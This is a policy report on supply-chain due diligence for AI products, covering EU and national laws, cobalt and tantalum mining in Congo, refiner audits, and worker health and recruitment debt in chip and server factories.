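| 1 | Model developer | Covered by the plan | Yearly risk analysis | Due diligence | Scoping; little reason to go deeper |
| 2 | Cloud company | Disputed | No duty without indications | Due diligence, low priority | Scoping; little reason to go deeper |
| 2 | Annotation firm | Disputed | Press reports about the firm would trigger duties | Due diligence, high priority | Scoping, then probably in-depth assessment |
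| 3 | Server maker | Disputed | Duties if reports name the maker | Due diligence, high priority | Scoping, then probably in-depth assessment |
| 5 | Fab | Disputed | No duty without indications | Due diligence | Scoping; in-depth assessment possible |
| 9 | Cobalt mine | Disputed | Duties only if the insurer can link the mine to its purchase | Due diligence, high priority | Scoping, then probably in-depth assessment |

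The German Act requires the insurer to check only the developer regularly, and the developer's own staff are mostly well-paid engineers. The people at greater risk work at tier 2 and beyond. If the insurer bought the same chatbot through the cloud company, the cloud company would become the direct supplier, the developer would move to tier 2 and the Nairobi firm to tier 3. The insurer would then no longer have to check the developer every year under the German Act, although nobody's work had changed.

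If a newspaper reports that the Nairobi firm pays less than the minimum wage, the insurer has substantiated knowledge under the German Act and must act. But its influence and its part in causing the harm both count when it sets priorities, so as one customer among many thousands, it could plausibly rank the problem low. Under the EU directive, companies rank harms only by severity and likelihood, and consider their influence later, when choosing measures. The insurer might ask the developer to name its annotation firms and disclose what they pay, and join other large customers in pressing for higher fees.

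The directive exempts insurers and other financial firms from looking into the customers who receive their services, but they must still look into their suppliers. Grabosch concludes that their duties typically concern only their own office operations, such as purchasing and staff conditions. A chatbot subscription is such a purchase, so an insurer that buys one must consider a cobalt mine nine contracts away. If the insurer sells a policy to a mining company, however, it has no duty under the directive toward that company's miners.

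### Servers, chatbots and the word "necessary"

Cloud companies use servers but do not sell them, so one could argue that the servers are equipment rather than part of the cloud company's supply chain. If that were right, Microsoft would have no duties towards workers at Foxconn, and the insurer's chain would break at tier 2.

The argument that a cloud company's servers fall outside its supply chain is weak under German law. A direct supplier is one whose supplies are "necessary" for the company's product or for the "provision and use" of its service, and nobody can provide cloud computing without servers. The government's FAQ counts even an industrial company's office supplies. The argument is somewhat stronger under the EU directive, which refers to "raw materials, products or parts of products" and could mean only things that end up in what the company sells. But the same sentence covers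 activities related to the provision of services, and a service usually has no physical parts. On the narrow reading, the word "manufacture" would mean little for service companies. The better view is that servers count, though no court has ruled on this. The Commission must publish guidelines on identifying harms by 26 July 2027, and these could settle the question.

The insurer's chatbot is a closer case. Insurers settled claims for centuries without one, so it is not strictly necessary. *Route Plan German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* (2022), an early guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, listed the meaning of "necessary" among the Act's unclear points. The government has since stated in its FAQ that companies must read the word broadly. If pens and paper count, so does a program that writes the insurer's letters. The FAQ does not bind the courts, but a company that ignored it would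 be taking a risk.

The broad reading protects workers less than it seems to. According to the same FAQ, companies can often disregard the risks of auxiliary services, such as cleaning and catering, or address them with little effort, because the buyer contributes little or nothing to the harm. An insurer could put a chatbot that summarises staff meetings in that category, but it would be harder to include one that answers every claim. Since the developer had the labelling done before the insurer became a customer, the insurer could also argue that it contributed nothing to the labellers' working conditions.

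The EU definition omits the word "necessary" and requires only that an activity be "related to" the company's goods or services. Grabosch points out that a company must first consider all harms in its chain, and that its own part in causing them matters only when it chooses measures. The insurer could still give the chatbot low priority, but it would have to argue that the harm is mild or unlikely.

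In Norway, how far the duties extend could depend on what the insurer uses the chatbot for. If it drafts replies to claims, it is an input to the insurance service, so the duties cover the whole chain behind it. If only the personnel department uses it, the developer may be only a "business partner", and it is doubtful whether the insurer must look beyond the developer. France's law has no comparable test. If the insurer has an established relationship with the developer, the plan must cover the work done under that relationship, whatever the tool is for.

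### Passing duties on by contract

No insurer can inspect nine tiers of suppliers itself, so it usually relies on a contract clause that asks the developer to respect a code of conduct and to obtain the same promise from its own suppliers. The developer puts the clause into its contract with the annotation firm, which puts it into its contracts with subcontractors, until in theory the promise reaches every workplace.

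Both statutes encourage companies to seek contractual assurances from their suppliers. Under the German Act, a company that has found a risk must take measures towards the direct supplier, including contractual assurances, training and checks. The EU directive requires companies, where relevant, to seek such assurances from direct partners. They "may" also seek them from indirect partners if other measures have failed. The Commission has until 26 July 2027 to publish guidance on voluntary model clauses.

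A clause can give the buyer a right to inspect, ask questions and suspend the contract, which it might not otherwise have. Suspension also depends on which country's law governs the contract. EU states must make suspension possible in contracts under their own law, but a contract between a Californian developer and a Kenyan firm is unlikely to fall under an EU state's law.

Companies pass the promise down the chain without the money needed to keep it. Suppose the Nairobi firm would need to pay its labellers $4 an hour to meet the clause, but the developer's fee leaves $2 for wages. The firm can refuse to sign and lose the work, or sign and break its promise. If it signs, every company above it holds a written assurance that the labellers earn a living wage, while they still earn $2. The labellers are not parties to any of these contracts and usually cannot sue on them. When the buyer discovers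 the breach, its simplest contractual remedy is to end the contract, and the labellers then lose their jobs.

Some clauses also stop at the first link because the buyer lacks bargaining power. A large developer sells on standard terms and has little reason to accept one insurer's code of conduct when it has thousands of customers. It may offer its own code instead. The annotation firm has no such choice, so weaker suppliers face stricter clauses.

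German guidance has tried to limit what companies can demand of their suppliers. According to *Collaboration in the supply chain between obliged enterprises and their suppliers*, the Act also affects suppliers that it does not bind. Linklaters' *German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* reports that BAFA, the supervising office, considers measures that plainly ask too much of a supplier invalid in principle and has announced action against companies that demand them. The law firm objects that this puts companies in a difficult position, since many have already renegotiated contracts with tens of thousands of direct suppliers. The complaint about timing is fair, but companies with that many suppliers are also the least likely to know whether those suppliers can afford the terms they signed.

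The EU directive deals more directly with costs and prices. A company must check whether its partners keep their assurances and, where relevant, change its own purchasing practices, which can include the price it pays. If the partner is a small or medium-sized firm, the terms must be fair and the buyer must pay for any outside audit. If complying with the code of conduct would threaten such a firm's survival, the buyer must offer proportionate financial support, such as a loan or a guarantee of further orders. An annotation firm with thousands of employees can count as small or medium-sized if its sales and assets are low enough, because a firm loses that status only when it exceeds two of the three limits on staff, sales and assets.

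These duties are strongest between firms that have a contract with each other. In the example, the developer sets the fee in Nairobi, so a duty to change purchasing practices would help the labellers most if it applied to the developer. The insurer can pay the developer more for its subscription, but it cannot ensure that the extra money reaches the labellers.

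## Evidence from cobalt and conflict-mineral mining

AI hardware uses so little cobalt that its link to abuses in the cobalt mines of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is much weaker than accounts of AI's human cost often suggest. Researchers have documented these abuses well, and some of the miners are children. AI is more closely linked to central Africa through its hardware's use of tantalum.

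### How much cobalt AI hardware uses

Makers of advanced chips wrap the thinnest copper wires in a film of cobalt about two nanometres thick, which keeps copper atoms from drifting under heavy current. TSMC can process about 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers a year. If it covered every wafer with fifteen such films and wasted nothing, it would use about 320 kilograms of cobalt. World demand in 2025 was 276,000 tonnes, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), which the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence prepared for the industry. Fabs waste much of the metal they deposit, but even using a hundred times as much cobalt would bring the total to only 32 tonnes.

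*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links AI to Congolese cobalt through data centres' backup batteries. Nickel-manganese-cobalt cells hold about 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour. If companies built 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in a year and gave each one ten minutes of battery power using only these cells, the batteries would contain about 670 tonnes of cobalt, or 0.24% of world demand. Spare capacity could double that. But many operators use lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain no cobalt. By comparison, electric vehicles used 113,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, about 41% of world demand.

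AI probably affects the cobalt market more through other products. Gas turbines, which contain cobalt alloys, power some new data centres, and phone makers fit larger batteries to run AI features. The Cobalt Institute mentions both as sources of growth but gives no separate figure for either.

### Tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold

The International Energy Agency lists tantalum, tungsten and tin, but not cobalt, among the minor materials that industries such as chips and AI servers depend on. Tantalum is used in capacitors, small parts that steady the current on a circuit board. According to Argus, a commodity news and price agency, the boards that house Nvidia's H100 chips use up to 25 of these capacitors, and AI data centres became a major driver of tantalum demand in 2025 and 2026.

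Nobody has published a reliable total for the tantalum used in AI servers. *Expert Assessment* (2025) estimates that a standard server contains 0.3 grams of tantalum and 1.2 grams of gold, and warns that data on AI data centres are scarce. An AI server with eight H100 boards could carry 200 tantalum capacitors. If each held a tenth of a gram, the server would contain 20 grams, and two million such servers would use 40 tonnes, about 2% of annual world mine production. The real share could easily be several times higher or lower, but it is probably well above the equivalent share for cobalt.

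| Metal | Main use in AI hardware | AI's rough share of world demand | Congo's rough share of world mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Some backup batteries; films in chips | Under 0.5% | 73% |
| Tantalum | Capacitors; films in chips | Perhaps 2% | 40% |
| Tin | Solder | Unknown, growing | Under 10% |
| Tungsten | Electrical contacts in chips | Unknown, small | Under 1% |
| Gold | Connectors, circuit boards | Under 0.5%, even counting all servers | 1–2%, without smuggled gold |

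### Conditions at Congolese mines

Large companies dig most of Congo's cobalt with machines. Three of them, CMOC of China, Glencore of Switzerland and Eurasian Resources Group of Kazakhstan, produced over 78% of the country's cobalt in 2025. Artisanal miners, who dig by hand and mostly work for themselves, supplied only 1% to 2% at the end of 2024, when prices were too low to make the work worthwhile. Earlier estimates of their share were as high as 30%.

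Siddharth Kara of the University of Nottingham surveyed more than 1,400 people in artisanal cobalt mining for *Blood Batteries* (2025). He classed about 37% of them as victims of forced labour and 9% as child labourers. The forced-labour figure depends heavily on how a researcher distinguishes coercion from poverty. The child-labour figure describes people interviewers met at work, so it gives little indication of how many children in the region mine.

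In 2017 Benjamin Faber, Benjamin Krause and Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra of the University of California, Berkeley, published a survey of 2,635 households in 150 mining communities and estimated that several thousand children worked in mining. UNICEF's 2014 estimate of 40,000, which campaigners still quote, covered all mines in southern Congo, not just cobalt mines.

Injuries are common among artisanal miners. Myriam Elenge and colleagues interviewed 180 of them at Lupoto in 2009, and 72% had had an accident in the previous twelve months. In 2019 a collapse on a Glencore concession killed 43 people who had entered to dig. In November 2025 at least 32 people died at the Kalando mine when a makeshift bridge collapsed, reportedly after gunfire from soldiers set off a panic.

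Industrial mines cause different harms. *The Road to Ruin?* (2021), a 28-month study by the British group RAID and its Congolese partner CAJJ, drew on about 130 interviews, mainly with current and former workers at five large mines. The groups estimated that contractors employed 57% of the workforce and found that most contract workers earned less than $402 a month, which the groups had calculated as a living wage. The findings are relevant to much of world supply because the five mines include some of the world's largest, but the groups could not draw a random sample of workers.

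Amnesty International and the Congolese group IBGDH studied evictions for *Powering Change or Business as Usual?* (2023). They interviewed more than 130 people at six mining projects around the city of Kolwezi and checked their accounts against satellite images and documents. In one district, families said the compensation they received from an expanding mine would not buy them an equivalent house. At Mukumbi, residents described soldiers burning down their settlement in 2016. Chemaf, the company that held the concession, denied responsibility.

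Congolese cobalt most likely comes from an industrial mine, where the typical complaints are about contract labour and lost homes. A buyer who asks only about child labour, the gravest harm, could miss these more likely ones.

### The export ban and the quotas

On 22 February 2025 the Congolese government banned all cobalt exports to push up a price that had fallen close to the cost of production. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which it plans to keep until the end of 2027, but delays in testing and paperwork kept all cobalt in the country until 2026. The basic quota for 2026 is 87,000 tonnes, less than half of what Congo mined in 2025. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the powder that is Congo's main cobalt export, rose from $5.90 to $25.25 a pound during 2025.

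High prices normally draw people back to the pits, but the new rules leave them with few legal buyers. The government gave no export quota to companies that had exported less than 100 tonnes in 2024, or to refinery owners that had not run their own mine in the past five years. A state company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt, has the sole right to buy artisanal cobalt, and its quota is 470 tonnes a month. Artisanal cobalt beyond that amount cannot be legally exported.

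Indonesia became the largest source of cobalt available to buyers, with 42,500 tonnes compared with the roughly 41,000 tonnes that left Congo before the ban. Buyers who moved there still faced human rights problems. Indonesia had the most alleged abuses in a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre count covering Chinese-linked mineral projects abroad, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese transition mineral abuses surge 190% overseas, says new study*.

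### Why tracing stops at the refiner

Artisanal cobalt can become impossible to trace to its mine within days. Traders at depots near the pits buy bags from many miners, pay by weight and grade, and tip the ore into one heap. A local plant dissolves the ore in acid and turns it into hydroxide. Refiners abroad then dissolve shipments from several mines together and produce battery chemicals or pure metal. Most of these refiners are in China, which makes 79% of the world's refined cobalt. A refiner's records may show that it bought from six mines last year, but not which of them supplied a given battery.

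The OECD's guidance on minerals reflects this by dividing the work between manufacturers and refiners. Manufacturers identify the refiners in their supply chain and check how those refiners buy minerals, and the refiners look into the mines. This is practical because there are few refiners. In 2025, 65 refineries that had some outside assessment made 88% of the world's refined cobalt.

Congo's quota rules could reduce mixing at an earlier stage, because a mining company that processes other people's ore may lose its quota. But the rules also give such a company a reason to hide that it bought the ore.

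### Refiner audits

The main audit programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) runs it, as a branch of the Responsible Business Alliance, a coalition of electronics makers and other companies. Auditors check whether a refiner knows where its material comes from and has dealt with the risks it found. Refineries in the programme made 84% of refined cobalt in 2025.

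A pass in the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audit of refiners reflects a "snapshot in time", according to the Initiative's *Further information about RMAP conformance*. Its slides from June 2026 also show that the basic audit covers only the risks in Annex II of the OECD guidance (Responsible Minerals Initiative, 2026). These include forced labour, the worst forms of child labour, payments to armed groups and bribery, but not low wages or evictions. A refiner could therefore pass while buying from a mine that had driven people off their land, unless it also chose the optional, wider assessment.

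Industry statistics can mislead about how much cobalt comes from audited mines. The Cobalt Institute reports that outside assessments covered 78% of the cobalt mined in 2025. But Benchmark counts 69.8% of world output as covered because an audited refiner processed it, whether or not an auditor visited the mine. The Copper Mark, which assesses mines themselves, had approved sites that produced 26%. Its 2025 approvals included Glencore's Katanga operation and Eurasian Resources Group's Metalkol, both among the five mines that RAID had studied. Conditions may have improved since RAID's research, but a certificate is weak evidence of that without new interviews with workers.

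In August 2026 the Chinese government undercut the audits. Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry banned people and organisations in China from dealing with the Responsible Business Alliance, which it accused of supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang. The order does not name the RMI, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) thinks the ban probably covers it. MLex's *Chinese mineral companies urged to halt Responsible Business Alliance cooperation* (2026) reports that the next day China's minerals trade chamber told companies to stop taking part in the RMI's audits, paying it fees and sending it data.

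In *Auditing the Auditors*, the law firm Steptoe expected Chinese refiners to lose their certificates one by one as these came up for renewal. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) avoided this with its *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026), which kept the latest complete assessment of each Chinese smelter and refiner valid "until further notice". Buyers can still cite the RMI's list, but the evidence behind its Chinese entries is getting older. The Chinese trade chamber's competing scheme assessed 23% of refined cobalt in 2025. All the refiners it assessed were Chinese and received the same grade.

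### Tagged bags

The tin and tantalum industries set up ITSCI, the best-known scheme for tracing tin, tantalum and tungsten from the mine. Government agents at an approved mine attach a numbered tag to each bag and record its weight. Traders add a second tag, and the exporter's paperwork must match both tags. The system depends on the agents tagging only bags from that mine.

*The ITSCI Laundromat*, a 2022 report by the campaign group Global Witness, estimated that about 80% of the minerals tagged at Nzibira in South Kivu in early 2021 came from elsewhere, including mines under militia control. ITSCI, which runs the tagging scheme, rejected the findings as misleading and said that its programme reports risks and does not guarantee that minerals are free of conflict. That is a fair description of its rules, but buyers had been treating the tags as a guarantee. The Responsible Minerals Initiative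 stopped recognising ITSCI later in 2022.

In April 2024 the M23 rebel group captured Rubaya, the source of about 15% of the world's tantalum, which cut the site off from tagging. United Nations experts reported that the rebels earned about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade, and that smugglers took the ore to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production. Rwanda denies this. Once smuggled ore carries a Rwandan tag, even an honest refiner would find it hard to tell it apart from ore mined in Rwanda.

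### Three laws on minerals

| Law | Minerals | Who must act | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Conflict Minerals Regulation | Tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold | EU importers of ore and metal above set volumes | January 2021 |
| EU Batteries Regulation | Cobalt, lithium, nickel, natural graphite | Companies that sell batteries or put them into use in the EU, with turnover of at least €40 million | 18 August 2027 |
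| Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act | Tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold | Companies with reporting duties to the US securities regulator that make products or have them made | First reports in 2014 |

The Conflict Minerals Regulation applies only to raw materials, so a company that imports tantalum powder must investigate its origin, but a company that imports servers containing tantalum capacitors need not. In October 2025, ten months before the Chinese order, the European Commission announced that it had recognised the RMI's programme (*First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation*, 2025). Metal importers may therefore use the RMI's audits as evidence. The Commission offers makers of finished products only a voluntary platform for sharing information, according to its leaflet *Responsible Minerals Information System* (2025).

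In 2025 Global Witness alleged that Traxys, a Luxembourg-based metals trader covered by the law, had bought Rwandan tantalum ore that included smuggled material from Rubaya. Traxys denied the allegation.

The Batteries Regulation is the only one of the three laws that covers cobalt. It requires companies to trace each material from the mine to their immediate supplier, manage risks such as child labour and forced labour, and have an outside body verify the result. These requirements were due to start in August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1561* (2025) postponed them by two years because member states had been slow to approve the verifying bodies and the industry schemes were not ready. The Chinese order makes it less likely that they will be ready in 2027.

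According to the German development ministry's FAQ (BMZ, 2026), the regulation gives victims no right to sue, although authorities can take batteries off the market. The Commission has proposed raising the turnover threshold to €150 million and requiring public reports every three years instead of annually. In the AI supply chain, the regulation would apply to the maker or importer of a data centre's backup batteries, but not to the cobalt in chips.

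Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act requires a company to ask whether its tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from Congo or a neighbouring country. If it has reason to think so, it must investigate the source and publish a report. The company may keep buying the minerals regardless of what it finds. Researchers disagree about how the law has affected miners. In 2017 staff at the US securities regulator said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the investigation and filed only the short form. Under earlier staff guidance, equipment that a company keeps and uses to provide a service is not a "product". A cloud company can therefore leave out the servers in its own data centres, which probably hold most of the tantalum it uses for AI.

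### What the technology companies report

Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet do not buy ore, so they send their suppliers questionnaires, collect the names of smelters and refiners, and compare them with the RMI's list. Their reports are therefore only as reliable as the suppliers' answers and the RMI's audits.

Apple goes furthest, naming its cobalt refiners as well as its smelters, and has reported that all those it identified took part in outside audits. TechInsights' *Recovered Cobalt in Rechargeable Batteries* notes that Apple promised in 2023 to use only recycled cobalt in its batteries by 2025. Apple has since reported reaching 99%. It calculates that share by mass balance, an accounting method that credits recycled metal to certain customers even when the refiner has mixed it with newly mined metal. In 2024, after M23's advance, Apple told suppliers to stop buying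 tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda. Congo still filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium.

Microsoft's mineral filings focus on devices such as the Surface and the Xbox. Its staff visited the artisanal mine at Mutoshi in December 2022, and the company then called for a coalition to make such mines safer. This approach helps miners more than a ban on their ore would, though one visit does not change conditions. Alphabet publishes the names of its smelters and refiners, and Nvidia expects its suppliers to use smelters that have passed an audit. None of these disclosures is enough to trace a particular AI server to a particular mine.

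### From a data centre to a mine under the general laws

The French vigilance law covers a mine only if "established commercial relationship" is read broadly, and even then it is more likely to cover large mines. An industrial mine that has supplied one refiner for years could qualify, but a digger who sells to whichever depot pays best that day could not, even though his work is more dangerous.

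Under the German Act, a company's duty to investigate a mine depends on substantiated knowledge. The Act prohibits unlawful evictions, and Amnesty has published the names of mines, but a cloud company has such knowledge only if it can also connect one of those mines to its purchases. It can do so if a battery maker discloses its refiner and the refiner names the mine in its public reports.

Norway's law covers mines from the start. If someone used the law's right to information to ask Microsoft about child labour in the mining of cobalt for its Norwegian data centres, Microsoft might well only refer them to the RMI's list.

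The EU directive will also cover the mine from July 2029, and a company that scopes its risks honestly would find it hard to leave out cobalt. But companies need to use only reasonably available information, and less of it will be available if Chinese refiners stay closed to foreign auditors. A cloud company could also lawfully end its own exposure by buying batteries without cobalt, as many already do for cost and fire safety.

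Tantalum is harder to avoid, because designers cannot always replace tantalum capacitors without enlarging the board. Unlike the Conflict Minerals Regulation, the directive obliges large buyers of finished servers to consider the mines that supplied the minerals in them. From 2029, a cloud company that has never imported tantalum powder will therefore have to ask its server makers about Rubaya.

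## Evidence from chip and server factories

Cloud companies can usually name the factories that made their servers and chips, even when they cannot name the mine that produced their tantalum. The main harms investigators have documented in such factories are illness among people who handled chemicals and debt among migrants who paid to get their jobs.

### Three steps of production

In a chip factory, machines coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, then print, etch and polish layer after layer of circuits. These factories use sources of radiation and hundreds of chemicals, many of them toxic. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Hazardous Chemical Exposure Control System*, the processes and materials change so quickly that researchers struggle to investigate long-term health risks.

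Packaging plants cut the wafers into chips, then connect, enclose and test them. Server makers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into racks. Both steps need more workers than wafer processing does.

| Step | Main firms and places | Documented harm | Buyer's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | TSMC in Taiwan; Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea | Blood cancers among former Korean workers; gas leaks; long hours | Almost none for the most advanced processors; three makers of AI memory |
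| Packaging and testing | TSMC and ASE in Taiwan; Intel and Infineon in Malaysia | Recruitment debt, low pay, long shifts | Several, but few for advanced AI chips |
| Server assembly and parts | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron in Taiwan, China and Mexico | Recruitment debt; reported labour transfers from Xinjiang | Many |

Building the fabs is dangerous too. Three workers died in a fall at a new TSMC fab under construction in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Three workers killed, one in intensive care after fall* reports at least nine construction deaths since 2024.

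### Leukaemia in Korean fabs

Hwang Yu-mi cleaned wafers with solvents on a Samsung production line and died of leukaemia in 2007, aged 22. Her father campaigned for official recognition that the work had killed her. An early government study of 113,443 chip workers found no clear excess of leukaemia. The Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency then tracked about 200,000 workers over ten years at nine factories, including some run by Samsung and SK hynix, and published its results in May 2019.

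Women in South Korea's chip industry were 1.19 times as likely to get leukaemia as the general population and 1.71 times as likely to die of it, according to Clarke's *Korea's chip industry has exposed women to leukemia risk*. Compared with employees in general, who tend to be healthier than the population as a whole, the ratios were 1.55 and 2.3. The agency could not identify the substances responsible but concluded that working conditions had contributed to the illnesses, according to GoodElectronics' *Government admits relatedness of fatalities and illnesses in South Korean semiconductor industry*. The affected workers had worked in the industry before 2010.

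A later article, *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers*, calls for caution about these results because there were few cases and because of detection bias. After years of publicity, chip workers may have seen doctors more often than other people, so doctors would have found more of their cancers. But detection bias should inflate diagnoses much more than deaths, and the ratios were higher for deaths than for diagnoses.

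Samsung had already settled in November 2018, when it apologised for failing to manage health risks properly and accepted an arbitration plan that pays up to 150 million won per illness (about $125,000 at the time). The plan covers subcontractors' staff as well as Samsung's own, and claimants do not have to prove that their work caused the disease.

### Health evidence since 2019

In the most detailed newer study, *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers*, Lee, Cho and Shin (2023) linked the personnel records of 65,782 people at one Korean company to national death records from 1998 to 2015. They do not name the company but place its first production line at Giheung, where Samsung has its oldest chip plant. For each group of workers, they divided the number of deaths by the number expected among Koreans of the same age and sex.

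Eight women who had operated machines died of leukaemia, against an expected 2.7, a ratio of 2.92. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 5.76. Office staff and engineers had no such excess. The excess is about five deaths among 19,921 women, too few to say much about individual jobs or chemicals. But the women's overall death rate was 29% below the national average, as expected for young people fit enough to be hired, which makes the raised leukaemia rate more striking.

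The excess appeared among women hired before 2005, for whom Lee and colleagues report a ratio of 14.5. That figure is probably too high. Its confidence interval is consistent with seven deaths against 0.5 expected, but all operators together had 2.7 expected deaths, and most of those should be among the women hired before 2005, because the study followed them longest. A ratio of three or four seems more plausible, and would still suggest that old production lines were more dangerous than newer ones.

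By contrast, an American study of more than 100,000 chip workers, paid for by the US industry association, found that fab workers died of leukaemia about a quarter less often than the general population. Kim, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2022) pooled the existing studies in *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk* and found no significant link between chip work and cancer. But they did not rule one out, because most studies had compared workers with the less healthy general population and had little information about exposure.

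The industry's strongest reply is that fabs have changed. In modern plants, robots carry wafers in sealed containers, so operators rarely come near the chemicals. Maintenance technicians still have to open the machines, though, and many work for subcontractors. Lee and colleagues had no records for subcontractors' staff and left out 3,422 foreign employees, so their study does not cover some of the people most likely to be exposed today.

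Kim Tae-jin, one such technician, maintained wafer-polishing machines for a subcontractor at Samsung's Hwaseong plant for 15 years. He died of blood cancer in August 2026, aged 46. His family applied for compensation in November, Choi (2026) reported in *아들에게 '빨리 낫고 제주도 가자' 약속했는데* for the Korean news site Pressian. According to Banolim, a group that supports sick chip workers, he replaced pads soaked in chemical waste and wore only an ordinary mask for most tasks.

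Banolim knows of 12 people with blood cancer at Hwaseong, seven of whom have died. This is weak evidence of an excess without the number of workers and their ages. At the death rates that Lee and colleagues used for Korean men, about 13 in 20,000 men would die of blood cancer over 20 years. But Banolim only hears of cases that families report, and nine of the 12 people worked on the same group of production lines, so the government has good reason to investigate.

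Three claims against SK hynix, the leading maker of the memory that sits beside Nvidia's AI processors, are even harder to assess as a group because the diseases and exposures differ. *혈액암·유방암·뇌종양* (Choi, 2026) describes a laboratory worker with breast cancer, a researcher with a brain tumour who had soldered chips for years, and a man with blood cancer who had worked with radiation equipment.

Some hazards, such as gas leaks and long working hours, are easier to prove. The South Korean labour ministry began chemical safety inspections at 25 chip makers in June 2026 after a series of fluorine gas leaks (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix fluorine leaks trigger safety inspections*). In Taiwan, a former TSMC company doctor used the company's sustainability report to show that 1,361 people had worked at least 80 hours of overtime a month in 2025, according to *TSMC 전직 사내 의사* (2026) in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh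 21. That is under 2% of TSMC's staff, but Taiwanese law normally caps overtime at 54 hours a month even when workers' representatives agree to an extension.

### Migrant workers and recruitment debt

Taiwan has about 750,000 registered migrant workers, mainly from Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Thailand, and around 480,000 of them work in manufacturing (Bengtsen, 2025). The AI boom has increased the chip industry's demand for migrant workers. The news site Rest of World interviewed Filipino chip workers and industry experts and found that many chip makers have production lines staffed almost entirely by Filipinos (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The workers described overnight shifts of up to 16 hours, verbal abuse and threats of deportation.

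Most of these migrant workers find their jobs through brokers. Taiwan limits how many migrants each employer may hire, and agencies compete for the places and charge the workers. A worker who borrows to pay the fee needs the job to repay the loan, and can change employers mid-contract only in narrow circumstances, such as the employer's death or the factory's closure, as JURIST's *Ministry issues forced labour guidelines after US trade action* (2026) explains. A high fee therefore creates a risk of forced labour, because the worker is in debt and holds a permit tied to one employer.

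The campaign group Transparentem has documented the fees in several investigations, summarised in its overview *Taiwan*. Between November 2025 and June 2026 it interviewed 24 workers at seven makers of electronics, cars and pumps, most of whom had borrowed to pay for their jobs. In an earlier investigation, workers reported fees of up to $6,000, plus $50 to $60 a month to a Taiwanese broker. Over a three-year contract, the monthly charges alone add up to about two months' basic pay. Some workers said their identity documents had been taken, but the suppliers in the earlier investigation were textile firms, so it is poor evidence that chip factories confiscate passports.

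One electronics case has a possible link to AI hardware. For *The Price of Work* (2025), Transparentem interviewed 22 Vietnamese workers at four suppliers, including the electronics maker Gianta. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, Amazon reopened the matter after Transparentem described photographs to it, and confirmed that Accton, which had bought from Gianta, provides "support" to Annapurna Labs. Annapurna is the Amazon subsidiary that designs its AI chips. The term "support" is vague, so the case establishes a business link but does not show that Gianta's workers made parts for AI servers.

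Electronics Watch, which monitors factories for public-sector buyers, gives the most detailed account of a chip plant. *Seeds of change for migrant workers in Taiwan's semiconductor plants* (2026) describes how the organization's local partner failed to gain access to workers at four factories before succeeding at a fifth, "Factory A". The partner interviewed nine Filipino workers there and checked their contracts and payslips. The contracts promised free accommodation, but the factory deducted dormitory fees from everyone's pay, even if they lived elsewhere, which left them earning less than the legal minimum wage. Their night-shift supplement was a quarter of what Taiwanese colleagues received. The sample is tiny, but the payslips are strong evidence of the deductions.

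The best survey covers Malaysia, a major centre of chip packaging, although it dates from 2014. The labour rights group Verité interviewed 501 electronics workers there and classed 28% as being in forced labour. Among the foreign workers, 94% did not hold their own passports.

Taiwan is now changing its rules, mainly under American pressure. In February 2026 the labour ministry published guidelines for companies on preventing forced labour. Transit Asia's *Taiwan's Ministry of Labor Issues "Reference Guidelines"* (2026) traces them to an American import ban on Giant bicycles and to a trade agreement with the United States. The agreement also requires Taiwan to stop employers and brokers from charging recruitment fees to migrants in manufacturing. In July the ministry rejected a petition against the planned fee ban, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOL stands by ban on migrant-paid recruitment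 fees despite petition* (2026). If the government enforces the ban, it could reduce migrants' debt more than any single buyer could.

### Silicon and workers from Xinjiang

Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University estimated in 2021 that China's Xinjiang region made about 45% of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, and linked producers there to state programmes that pressure Uyghurs into jobs. The connection to chips is much weaker, because chip makers need far purer polysilicon and buy most of it from German, American and Japanese firms. Forced labour could still enter the supply chain one step earlier, through the raw silicon that such firms refine.

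In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute used Chinese official and media reports to document transfers of Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, including a Foxconn plant in Zhengzhou that mainly makes iPhones. Outside investigators could not interview the workers freely, and the Chinese government says the transfers are voluntary.

### Audits under the industry code

The electronics industry relies mainly on the Responsible Business Alliance, the coalition that also runs the refiner audits. Its members, who include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, TSMC and Foxconn, adopt a code of conduct and ask their direct suppliers to follow it. The code limits the working week to 60 hours except in emergencies, bars employers from holding workers' identity documents and requires them to repay any recruitment fees workers have paid.

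Auditing firms approved by the Alliance spend several days at a factory, inspecting records and dormitories and interviewing workers, and score it out of 200. The factory usually pays for the audit, though a customer can. The factory receives the full report and can share it with its customers. The public sees overall statistics and whatever individual companies choose to publish, so a journalist or union usually cannot check a particular factory's result.

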